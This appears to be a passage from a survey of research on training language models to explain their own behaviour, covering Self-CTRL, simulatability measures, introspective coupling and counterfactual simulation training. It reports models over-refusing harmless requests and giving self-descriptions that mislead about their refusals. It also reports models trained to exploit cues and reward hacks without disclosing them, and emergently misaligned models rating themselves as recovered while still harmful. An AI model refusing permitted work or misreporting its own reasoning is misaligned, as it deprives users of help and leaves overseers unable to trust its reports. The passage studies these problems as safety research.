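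The main test uses a measure from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A forecaster, here another language model, again guesses with and without the explanation. Normalised simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the forecaster's accuracy from 80% to 90%, NSG is 0.5. An NSG of 1 means the forecaster makes no mistakes once it has the explanation, and 0 means the explanation doesn't help.

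A negative value means the explanation misleads the forecaster. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve. A forecaster who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would drive straight on again.

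Language models can forecast another model's outputs quite accurately without seeing its explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test so that a forecaster that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, forecasters given no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour scored above 70%, apparently because they solved the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

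For the Self-CTRL test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 requests near the line between harmful and harmless, 40 for each category. It then predicted whether the trained model would refuse each request, both with and without seeing the model's stated rule. Pres and colleagues also measured safety with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They measured overcaution with 300 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

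| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NSG | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.09 | 15% | 1–3% |
| Explanation training (λ = 0) | 0.81 | below 15% | 3% |
| Mixed training (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour training (λ = 1) | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

(The starting rate of harmless refusals is a range because the paper's text implies 3% in one sentence and gives 1% in another.)

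Before explanation training, the model's rules made Gemini slightly worse at predicting the model's behaviour. After training, Gemini predicted that behaviour correctly 73% of the time without a rule, and the NSG of 0.81 implies about 95% with one.

Mayne and colleagues found NSG values between 0.11 and 0.37 for 18 models without consistency training, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The small Llama model trained with Self-CTRL is better compared with the same model before training. Its higher score doesn't show that it explains itself two or more times as well as those 18 models, because the tests differed. The 18 models explained single answers to questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and five forecasters predicted their answers to slightly altered cases. Llama described its general policy on refusals to a single forecaster.

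### What the rise from 36% to 92% measures

The paper's abstract reports that Self-CTRL improved an outside auditor's refusal predictions from 36% to 92%. These figures come from another test, in which Gemini reads the model's rule and writes new requests, some that the model should refuse under the rule and others that it should answer. The model refused 36% of the "should refuse" requests before explanation training and 92% after. The trained model also complied with 99% of the "should answer" requests.

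The figure is closer to a measure of whether the model refuses what it said it would refuse than of how accurately it predicts its refusals in general. Each version of the model is tested on requests based on its own stated refusals, so a model can improve its score by saying it would refuse less.

Examples in the paper's appendix suggest that this happened. In one, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects come first. Before training, the model wrote the policy, and its rule for requests about human control of AI was a vague one about not revealing its inner workings. After explanation training, it still wrote the policy, but its rule ruled out hacking credit card systems, describing suicide methods and giving instructions for physical harm. No jurors judged that the response followed the rule before training, and all of them did afterward.

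The new rule is accurate in a sense, because the model probably would refuse those things, and a reader could infer that it will do almost anything milder. But the rule has nothing to do with control over AI, which the question was about. The jurors were instructed to answer "no" if a rule was irrelevant to the request, so this one should have failed.

This also affects how to read the NSG of 0.81. The 400 borderline requests did not come from the model's rules, so the model couldn't improve its score on them just by writing rules that commit it to less. But Gemini can infer from a rule that mentions only extreme harms that the model is permissive, and that alone may correct many of its wrong guesses on borderline requests. A useful control would give Gemini only the model's refusal rate in each category. If Gemini predicts better with the rules than with those rates, the rules carry information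 about which requests the model refuses, not only how many.

Poché and colleagues recommend a similar precaution after finding that explanations can score well for the wrong reason. When they hid the class names from their forecasters, the best-scoring explanation was one that only revealed those names.

### Safer behaviour that is harder to predict from the rules

Behaviour training worked well as safety training, cutting successful attacks from 15% to 0.5%, but the model also refused 10% of harmless requests. That is at least three times the starting rate, and users would notice it, although Pres and colleagues call the shift small. In one example, a user writing a story asks for clever but harsh comebacks for a bullied character. The behaviour-trained model refuses, while the model with mixed training suggests assertive replies.

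The model seems to have kept its general knowledge. Its accuracy on the academic exam MMLU stayed within about two percentage points of the original 62% in every setting, although 200 questions are too few to detect a small loss reliably.

Training the model to follow its rules did not make the rules better predictors of its behaviour, and NSG fell from −0.09 to −0.29. Pres and colleagues explain that the untrained rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them made it more cautious in general, which Gemini could predict without reading any rule. Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose from 73% to 78.5%, leaving less room for the rule to improve its predictions.

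That explains why the gain would be small, but not why it is negative. An NSG of −0.29 implies that reading the rule lowered Gemini's accuracy from 78.5% to about 72%. Pres and colleagues also suggest that the model learned to satisfy its rules on the training requests but not on new ones, which is probably part of the answer. In that case, behaviour training mostly taught the model to be cautious, and its statements remained a poor guide to when it would be.

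A comparison with simpler training supports the same conclusion. The team trained a baseline model whose judge saw only the request and the response, and decided whether it would endorse the response as its own. When Gemini wrote test requests from the rule, behaviour training raised refusals of requests that should be refused from 36% to 62%. The baseline did slightly better, although its training never involved a stated rule. Pres and colleagues suggest that models may already have some usable self-knowledge, and that a sampled rule can narrow the reward too much. Self-CTRL scored higher with the jury, 0.77 against the baseline's 0.61, but the jury's score was the reward Self-CTRL was trained on.

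The case for pairing a model's statements with its behaviour in training is much stronger for improving explanations than for improving behaviour. Explanation training scored 0.84 with the jury, while an explanation baseline whose judge never saw a response scored only 0.42. For behaviour, ordinary self-judgement may provide most of the benefit.

### Vague rules and how to prevent them

In early attempts, the model often ended up giving the same principle, such as "be safe", for every category. Almost any response can be read as following "be safe", so the principle rarely conflicts with the model's behaviour, but a user can't predict from it what the model will do.

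Vague self-descriptions are a bigger problem in ordinary language than in the coin task. A model that hedges by giving every coin a bias of 0.5 loses points whenever its flips lean one way, because a bias of 0.5 spreads probability evenly over all sequences of flips and leaves less for the lopsided ones. Pres and colleagues wanted jurors to work in the same way, by estimating how likely each response was under the rule. But the estimates varied too little to be useful, and it was hard to stop jurors from judging whether the response was good in itself. So the jurors decide only whether the response complies with the rule, and a vague rule is easy to comply with. Pres and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their approach.

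To compensate, they merged overlapping principles into distinct categories, so that no single general principle would suit them all. They prompted for concrete, testable criteria instead of an open-ended principle. They also used a jury instead of a single judge, so that one judge's view of "safe" would not decide every case.

Refusing everything is another degenerate solution, because a model that claims to refuse every request and then does so is perfectly consistent. Whenever training changes behaviour, the reward for a response is therefore

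r = r_jury + 0.4 · r_engage,

where r_engage comes from a judge that marks down refusals the rule doesn't call for. The team also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples and, in the one-sided settings, penalised drift in whichever output they were not training. This combines the two remedies that Pres and colleagues had proposed in their position paper.

The drift penalty limits changes in behaviour but doesn't prevent them. Explanation training also lowered the success of HarmBench attacks somewhat, although it was meant to leave behaviour unchanged. The model's explanations and its behaviour depend on the same weights, so changing one can affect the other.

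These measures stopped the model from answering "be safe" to everything and from refusing everything, but they did not stop it from listing only extreme harms. A list of crimes is concrete and testable, as the prompt requires, but it can be nearly as uninformative about an ordinary request as "be safe".

The training requests matter as much as the reward. If a model answers every privacy question in its training set, the rules "I answer privacy questions" and "I answer privacy questions unless they ask for someone's home address" fit its behaviour equally well. Both rules then earn the same reward, even if only one is true. The data must therefore include both requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, preferably close to the boundary between the two.

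Pres and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. Qwen complied with nearly all the training requests, so the jury was almost unanimous from the start and consistency scores were high before training began. Training raised them further, to around 0.8, about the same as Llama's. But the rules still predicted Qwen's refusals poorly, and simulatability improved very little. Behaviour and mixed training did make Qwen safer, but it again refused more harmless requests.

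The consistency score was high even though the explanations were uninformative, so anyone using the method would need to check for this separately, for instance by counting how often the model refuses in the training data. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests near the refusal boundary but leave that experiment to future work. Until someone runs it, the evidence for the large gain in predicting refusals comes from one small model.

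### Rare behaviour and inner causes

Self-CTRL can only teach a model to describe behaviour that turns up during training. Pres and colleagues expect it to miss rare behaviours and patterns that take many samples to detect, and they did not test it on requests designed to trick the model. They note that this matters for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Auditors worry most about these cases, and a rule that is right about 95% of borderline requests could still be wrong about every such case. Pres and colleagues also warn that behaviour training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

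*Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes reports of a model's general properties from causal self-explanations, which identify what drove a specific response. Self-CTRL trains models to give general reports, in the form of rules. A model might accurately describe which requests it refuses and still give a false reason for refusing one of them.

Parcalabescu and Frank's point that matching outputs may have separate causes applies here too. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model's statements can differ from its behaviour. The researchers used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. They applied the same vectors to four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, while the models filled in questionnaires about risk and while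 the models played gambling-like games.

Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed questionnaire answers by more than the threshold set by random vectors in 31 of 40 tests, but their effect on behaviour exceeded the threshold in none of 40 tests. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. By combining a vector of each kind, the team could make a model report more willingness to take risks while taking less risk, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

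These models had no consistency training, and risk-taking may differ from refusal. Still, the result shows that a small model's self-descriptions can be largely separate from whatever drives its choices. Self-CTRL might connect the two, or it might make the self-descriptions more accurate without connecting them. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that researchers should judge consistency objectives by whether they build this connection inside the model. Researchers could test for it by steering a Self-CTRL-trained model to change how often it refuses, without further training, and checking whether its stated rule changes too.

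## Do trained explanations keep up when the model's behaviour changes?

An explanation that was accurate when a model learned it may become inaccurate if the model later changes, and explanation training can itself cause such changes.

Suppose a trainer records how a model behaves, writes explanations that fit the record, and fine-tunes the model to produce them. If the fine-tuning also changes the model's ordinary answers, the explanations become outdated, and even a model that learned them perfectly would be describing how it behaved before training.

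Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* gives trainers three options: write new labels at every step, renew them from time to time, or keep the old ones and hope that behaviour doesn't shift too much. With Self-CTRL, Pres and colleagues take roughly the first option, which requires generating new responses throughout training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by fine-tuning only the model that explains and leaving the model it describes unchanged. Their labels cannot become outdated, but anyone using the method has to keep two models, one to do the work and one to explain it.

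Trainers can also try to keep the model's behaviour from changing during explanation training. *Would this change your answer?* describes an attempt with Qwen3-8B, which learned to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its response. A penalty on drift kept the model's ordinary output about as close to the original's as compressing the original to four bits per weight would. The penalty did not improve the predictions, so outdated labels were probably not what limited them. It may still be useful because it would let a developer run explanation training after all other training without disturbing the finished model, though the problem would return with the next update.

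### Testing explanations against old and new behaviour

Guo and colleagues tested the option that takes the least work, which is to keep the old labels. Their main model was Qwen3-8B. Their main task, Hint-MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions with an added line such as "Hint: A".

To make a label, they ask the model the question with the hint and again without it. The label gives the answer without the hint and whether it differs from the answer with the hint. For example, if the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the label is that the answer would change to B. In training, the model sees the hinted question, is asked how its answer would change without the hint, and learns to reply with the label. This test asks for a prediction that researchers can check by rerunning the question without the hint, whereas the usual cue test checks whether the model's reasoning mentions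 the cue.

The training loss has two parts:

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))].

Here q is the question about the hint and e is the label. In the second part, x is an ordinary prompt, y is an answer to it, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities and p gives the current model's. The first part falls as the model learns the labels. The second part, the behaviour regulariser, rises as the model's answers to ordinary prompts drift from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Guo and colleagues used λ = 1 in the main experiments. The regulariser reduced the drift but did not stop it, and the test depends on the drift that remained.

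The original model might answer A to a question with the hint and B without it, then answer B both times after training. The old explanation, that the answer would change to B without the hint, is now false. A model that had only learned to imitate explanations of the original would still give it, while one whose explanations follow its current behaviour would say that the answer would stay B. Guo and colleagues call it introspective coupling when a model's explanations fit its current behaviour better than the behaviour its training labels were based on.

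They ran the test on three tasks, with a separate model for each. In the second, the model judges stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue is an instruction that asks for a verdict on "the person" in the post. Without it, the model sees only a first-person story and may judge the writer more leniently. In the third, the model receives harmless and harmful requests, and the cue describes the user, for example as a certified sex-education teacher. Another model judges whether the response is a refusal.

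On held-out examples where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on Hint-MMLU, 82% on the moral judgements and 63% on the refusals. The training data contained no explanations based on the new behaviour. On Hint-MMLU, the same pattern appeared in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

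Those percentages leave out the larger set of questions on which the two versions agree. Over all the Hint-MMLU questions, the explanations matched the current model about 88% of the time and the original 78.5%. The untrained model, given a few examples to copy, scored only 14% to 18% across the three tasks. So the training worked, but about one explanation in eight was still wrong about the model that gave it. Coupling only compares two scores, so a model whose explanations matched its current behaviour 40% of the time and its old behaviour 30% of the time would also show it.

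To test whether the drift had made the model easier to describe, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the drifted model. The copy scored 78.5%, the same as the drifted model had scored at explaining the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The drifted model explained itself better than this copy did, which also bears on the dispute over privileged access, where other experiments have produced conflicting results.

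### What the effect depends on

Without the regulariser, the effect reverses, and explanations fit the original model better than the current one. On Hint-MMLU, the unregularised model ended up giving the same pair of answers as the original on about 54% of the training questions, compared with about 86% for the regularised model. Most of this drift happened in the first thousand training steps and affected the answers to hinted questions. A light penalty prevented the reversal, and coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005.

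Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to stay mostly true of the current model throughout training. They tested this by writing new labels from the model's current behaviour at every step and falsifying a fixed share of them. When at least 70% of the labels were true, the explanations followed the current model. At 60% or less, they described both the original and the current model poorly. The model's behaviour had drifted about equally far from the original in every run, so how closely it matched the labels mattered more than how closely it matched the original model.

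The 70% threshold probably doesn't apply more widely, because Guo and colleagues ran this experiment at five times their usual learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. They raised it because at the usual rate, even many false labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

Another experiment produced coupling well below the threshold. It replaced a growing share of Qwen's labels, from none to all, with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the regulariser kept Qwen's behaviour near its starting point. The two models' labels agree on only 53% of questions. Even so, at every mixture, Qwen's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than that of the original Qwen or Llama. In the unregularised run, the effect had reversed at a similar level of agreement, so the share of true labels can't be the only thing that matters.

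Borrowed labels would save developers from running every question twice for each new model, but they made the explanations much less accurate. With Qwen's own labels, 88% of the explanations matched its current behaviour, compared with 69% with Llama's labels.

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis came from varying the learning rate. A higher rate makes the model drift further, so fewer of its old labels remain true and, under the hypothesis, coupling should weaken. Instead, the explanations' accuracy advantage for the current model over the original grew as the rate rose, and there was no advantage at the lowest rate. The explanations became less accurate about both versions, but accuracy fell faster for the original. Choosing the rate with the largest advantage would therefore have produced less accurate explanations.

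Guo and colleagues call this an open problem and suspect that several factors compete. In the abstract of the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they wrote that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar to the model's behaviour, but they dropped "only" in the later paper.

The effect also depends on the fine-tuning method. Guo and colleagues mostly adjusted all of the model's weights, but many developers use LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources. It trains a small set of added weights whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the effect was missing at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and kept growing up to 256. Behaviour drifted at every rank, so a lack of drift doesn't explain why the effect was missing at lower ranks. Some training of this kind does use ranks below 96, such as the Qwen3-8B experiments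 in *Would this change your answer?*, which used a rank of 64.

### Do the answer and the explanation share a computation?

In the gambling experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, internal changes that altered a model's choices had only weak and inconsistent effects on its descriptions of itself. Guo and colleagues used activation patching to look for strong and consistent effects in their trained models.

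As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, save the activations at a single layer and token, and paste them into the same place while the model processes another prompt. If this moves the output towards the first prompt's output, the activations at that place hold information the output depends on.

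Guo and colleagues paired questions that carried the same hint but called for different explanations, because removing the hint would change the answer to one and not the other. They measured the effect of each patch with

NLD = (patched − target) / (source − target),

where each term is the score that the network gives to a particular output. The source is the run that supplies the activations, and the target is the run that receives them, before any patch. If the score is 8 in the source run and 2 in the target run, and the patch raises the target's score to 5, the NLD is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the source's score.

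They measured the effect of patching at many layers and tokens, once while the model was answering the hinted question and once while it was explaining. If the answer and the explanation rely on the same activations, a patch with a large effect on one should have a large effect on the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the regularised model, 0.53 in the unregularised model and 0.20 in the original.

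The answering and explaining prompts contain the same question and hint, but the original model's low correlation shows that this overlap doesn't produce a high correlation without training. The result doesn't prove that the explanation draws on the decision itself, because both could depend on an earlier step, such as how strongly the network registers the hint.

The evidence is also weaker for the other half of the explanation, the model's account of what it would have answered without the hint. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis for that answer. Patching from questions where the answer would change to questions where it would not moved the answer and the explanation together, but they found no such link in the reverse direction. The largest effects were about half the size of those in the main test. The repeated analysis is noisier because the two prompts no longer share the tokens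 being compared, but the asymmetry remains unexplained.

### Behaviour that the explanations never covered

The changes in behaviour described so far were side effects of explanation training. Guo and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour on purpose, by mixing in other training data without explanations.

One experiment used invented multiple-choice questions about nonsense science, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a certain crystal. The model learned the answers to one set, but its explanation training covered only Hint-MMLU. Its explanations of how a hint affected its answers were right for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of a new set. A model with the same explanation training but no training on nonsense questions explained the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

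The 90.5% is not very surprising, because once the model has memorised that the answer is C, it can use that memory to report that it would say C without the hint. The new set is more informative because its questions have no right answer to recall. The model nearly always followed the hint there, so it was easy to predict whether its answer would change, but the explanation also had to name the letter the model would choose without the hint. The model's choices were spread almost evenly over four letters, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. The explanations succeeded on nearly 80% of questions, which suggests that the model can draw on whatever determines its choice of letter when it explains itself.

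They then mixed in more ordinary data. They combined Hint-MMLU with either real chatbot conversations or warm, empathetic replies of a kind that makes models more sycophantic, and the refusal task with either general web text or blunt refusals of harmful requests. All four mixtures changed the model's behaviour, and each time its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old. Its explanations also fitted the new behaviour better than those of a model that had gone through explanation training without the extra data, so the model was describing more than the part of its behaviour that had stayed the same.

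General ability mostly fell only slightly in the two models tested for it. But the model trained on refusals and web text lost about 5 percentage points on grade-school maths and nearly 7 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

In these experiments, the extra training ran at the same time as the explanation training. A developer who updates a model months later may not repeat the explanation training, so it also matters whether explanations stay accurate when the other training comes later. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-4o to predict its own responses, then changed its behaviour with further fine-tuning. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They had shifted towards the new behaviour without more training in self-prediction, but were still wrong almost two-thirds of the time.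 The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5.

### Single prompts and general descriptions

Each model in Guo and colleagues' study learned one task with one kind of cue and a fixed form of explanation. The method also needs examples in which the cue changes the behaviour. In the refusal data, a description of the user almost never turned a helpful response into a refusal, and the model never learned to predict that change. If a later update made it refuse requests from certain kinds of user, its explanations could easily leave this out.

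General self-descriptions may be harder to keep up to date than predictions about a single prompt. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, such as how often they give up a correct answer on a given subject when a user objects. The models learned to predict the rates in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved. A prediction that matches the records could therefore describe the earlier model rather than the current one. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because training on new labels may change the behaviour again.

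They also suggest why the results for single prompts look better. When a model explains how a hint affected its answer, the prompt contains the question, so the network can compute the answer again as it reads. Training can connect the explanation to that computation, which fits the patching results. But no single prompt makes the network compute how often it gives way to users across a whole subject. Training may only be able to store that rate as a fact, which won't update when the behaviour changes. This is a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to doubt that the general rules Self-CTRL produces would stay accurate after a later update without more training.

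Some general self-descriptions shift with a model's behaviour even without explanation training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured harm and self-rating was 0.79.

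This relationship is strong for models that nobody had trained to describe themselves, but it may not require self-knowledge. A model that has learned to give harmful answers to all sorts of questions may call itself evil for the same reason it gives bad advice.

The self-ratings were also least reliable after the repair. Retraining cut the full-size trivia model's measured harm from 0.80 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published averages imply that harm in the two smaller models fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, yet the average self-rating across all three sizes fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not directly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues measured harm by the worst of ten responses. But the smaller models rated themselves as largely recovered while their worst responses remained almost as harmful as before, so their self-ratings were poor evidence that the retraining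 had worked.

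## Do trained explanations hold on questions unlike the training ones?

People who ask a deployed model why it did something odd don't know the cause and didn't choose the behaviour in advance. In most experiments on trained explanations, the researchers choose both the behaviour and its cause, as Guo and colleagues did with their planted cues. A model could pass such a test by learning how cues affect it, without learning anything about the rest of its behaviour.

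How reliable these explanations are therefore depends on how accurate they remain on questions unlike those used in training. Self-CTRL's tests on new coins and new categories of request were mild, since the form of the question stayed the same. Harder tests first change the cue, then change the kind of influence, and finally ask an open question that names no cause.

### Reasoning that helps predict a changed answer

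Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that lets a reader predict how the model would answer a changed question. Each training example is a pair of questions. In the cue version of the training, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question omits it. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for both questions.

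Another language model, the simulator, then reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed question. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if wrong. Every question has two options, so a model that switches from the cued option can only switch to the other one.

When the reasoning scores 0, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, usually to state that the cue influenced the answer. The simulator checks each rewrite, for up to ten attempts. A successful rewrite becomes a positive example and the original a negative one. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, the loss is

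L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)),

where x is the question, r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and answer in the positive example, and r⁻ and y⁻ are those in the negative one. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the helpful reasoning and less likely to write the unhelpful kind. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, so positive examples count for more. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction, for better or worse, compared with a prediction from the answer alone.

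Setting that weight high has the side effect of training the model to follow cues, because reasoning mostly corrects a prediction when the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts found that a value of 5 kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models, and that higher values could raise it.

They measured success with the G-mean,

G = √(recall × specificity).

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator identifies from the reasoning, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A simulator that finds half the influenced answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others scores √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.7, while one that flags every answer scores 0 because its specificity is 0.

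For GPT-OSS-120B, the G-mean rose by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four sets of logic, ethics and law questions. On the logic questions, recall went from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator's score didn't improve when it couldn't see the reasoning, so the gain came from what the model wrote.

The training used six cues and also carried over to six others, on which the G-mean reached 81%. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting levelled off at around 67% and took more than five times as long to reach a given score. A smaller model trained only on MMLU improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions.

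Size seems to have helped the models generalise from the training. Before training, Qwen models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters were about equally open in their reasoning, both scoring about 35% on the new cues. After training, the 4-billion model scored 61% and the 235-billion model 70%, though a 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest.

The training makes the model's reliance on a cue visible, but the model still relies on it. For example, one physics question asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a stray comment marks the wrong option, "four times as much", as correct. Before training, the model simply said that option was correct. After training, it worked out that the pull would double and noted that the comment seemed physically wrong, but still chose the marked option.

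### Admitting to a cue while learning to exploit it

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method that also rewrites reasoning, called verbalization fine-tuning. They looked for cases in which a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the model didn't mention it. Claude 4 Sonnet then took Llama's reasoning from the same question without the cue and edited it to say that the cue had changed the answer. They trained Llama to imitate the edited reasoning for two kinds of cue.

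On five other kinds, the share of influenced answers that acknowledged the cue rose from 8% to 43%. The team then deliberately corrupted the model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever a cue pointed to them. They counted undetected cheating as

(1 − share acknowledged) × share influenced.

After this stage, the model followed the cues almost every time but acknowledged them 94% of the time, so about 6% of its answers were undetected cheating. Without the fine-tuning, 88% were. The rate was highest, at 99%, for a model that consistency training had taught to ignore cues. That training had worked well until the new reward favored following them.

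The 94% is impressive because the reward gave no credit for admitting anything. But the 43% is a better measure of transfer, since the reinforcement learning included the five "new" cues. Also, a model that follows nearly every cue could reach a high rate by mentioning cues indiscriminately, even if it couldn't tell which ones affected its answer.

Counterfactual simulation training penalises false claims of influence, because they also mislead the simulator. In Hase and Potts's comparison on GPT-OSS-120B, their method raised the G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. They compared only the fine-tuning step, so the result doesn't show how the two methods would perform under a corrupt reward.

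### Where the gains stop

Hase and Potts also ran their method on generic counterfactuals, for which a language model writes a related question. For example, it might swap "most" for "least" or ask about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. Hase and Potts kept only the changed questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator had to rely on the reasoning. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend oversampling a model's errors to keep simulators from scoring well by using their own knowledge.

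Here the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. This is plain accuracy, not a G-mean, so the two gains aren't on the same scale. On the law questions and one of the two ethics sets, the simulator improved just as much without seeing the reasoning, so the gain there came from the model's answers becoming easier to guess, not from better explanations. Accuracy did not rise on MMLU. Models trained on cues did not improve on generic counterfactuals, nor did models trained on generic counterfactuals improve on cues.

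A side experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. The model picked a cue at random to discuss. If the changed question had a professor's opinion and the reasoning discussed a stray comment, the reasoning didn't help the simulator. A cue in the prompt identifies what the model has to account for, but for a generic change, the model has to guess which of its many assumptions the reader will want to know about.

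The method also failed on cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favour an option. The model had trained on cues against an option, though the paper's abstract describes the result as a failure to generalise. It fitted the training examples perfectly but still couldn't explain the cues' effect on new questions. With only two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so a model that understood its own reliance on cues should have found the two kinds of cue similar. Hase and Potts point to language models' known trouble with negation. Whatever the reason, what the model learned seems tied to the form of the cue.

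Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar boundary between the influence of a single inserted word, as when "Jordan stayed late" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late", and that of a stated opinion, such as a teacher's. They rewarded an explanation for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out otherwise. They then measured the correlation between influence on the answer and mention in the explanation.

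Correlations reached 0.664 on new questions from the training datasets and 0.691 on other datasets. Training on one kind of influence carried over very little to the other. The best result was 0.178, for Llama 3.1 8B trained on inserted words and tested on opinions. The reverse failed, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. If, for example, half the insertions changed the answer, a correlation of 0.66 could mean that explanations mentioned 83% of the insertions that mattered and 17% of those that didn't, while 0.18 could mean 59% and 41%.

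Cheah and colleagues also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this fairly well, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.66. When the same models had to explain an answer in words, they often wrote that the insertion had made no difference. So a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to report it. (The paper prints identical scores for its two training methods on opinions, which may be a copying error, so the exact sizes need some caution.)

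General self-descriptions have the same problem. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models to state how often they behave a certain way under given conditions improved other statements of that type, but not predictions about particular items. Training on single prompts did not help models describe their general tendencies. More training may change this. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate self-report lagged far behind performance on the underlying task, then emerged abruptly and partly carried over to other tasks. An experiment that stops early could miss this sudden improvement.

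### Finding real causes by experiment

If models learn to explain only the kinds of influence they are trained on, one remedy is to train them on many kinds. Planted cues can't supply that variety. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for surprising behaviour in real conversations and runs experiments to find the causes.

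CHIVE takes prompts mainly from WildChat and has the model answer each one 10 to 30 times. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also sets a fixed yes-or-no question for identifying the behaviour in a response. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version, and measures how the behaviour's frequency changes. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

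In one case, misleading input names led Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program incorrectly. The program contained a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Other edits ruled out rival explanations. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, and the error rate was still 73% when a comment explained what the inputs did.

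Each investigation supplies two kinds of training data. For counterfactual prediction, the model receives its own response and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, and it answers yes or no. True claims come from edits that changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false ones from edits that the investigator thought promising but that changed it by 15 points or less. For open-ended explanation, the model answers "why did you do that?" by reporting the causes and the experiments that support them.

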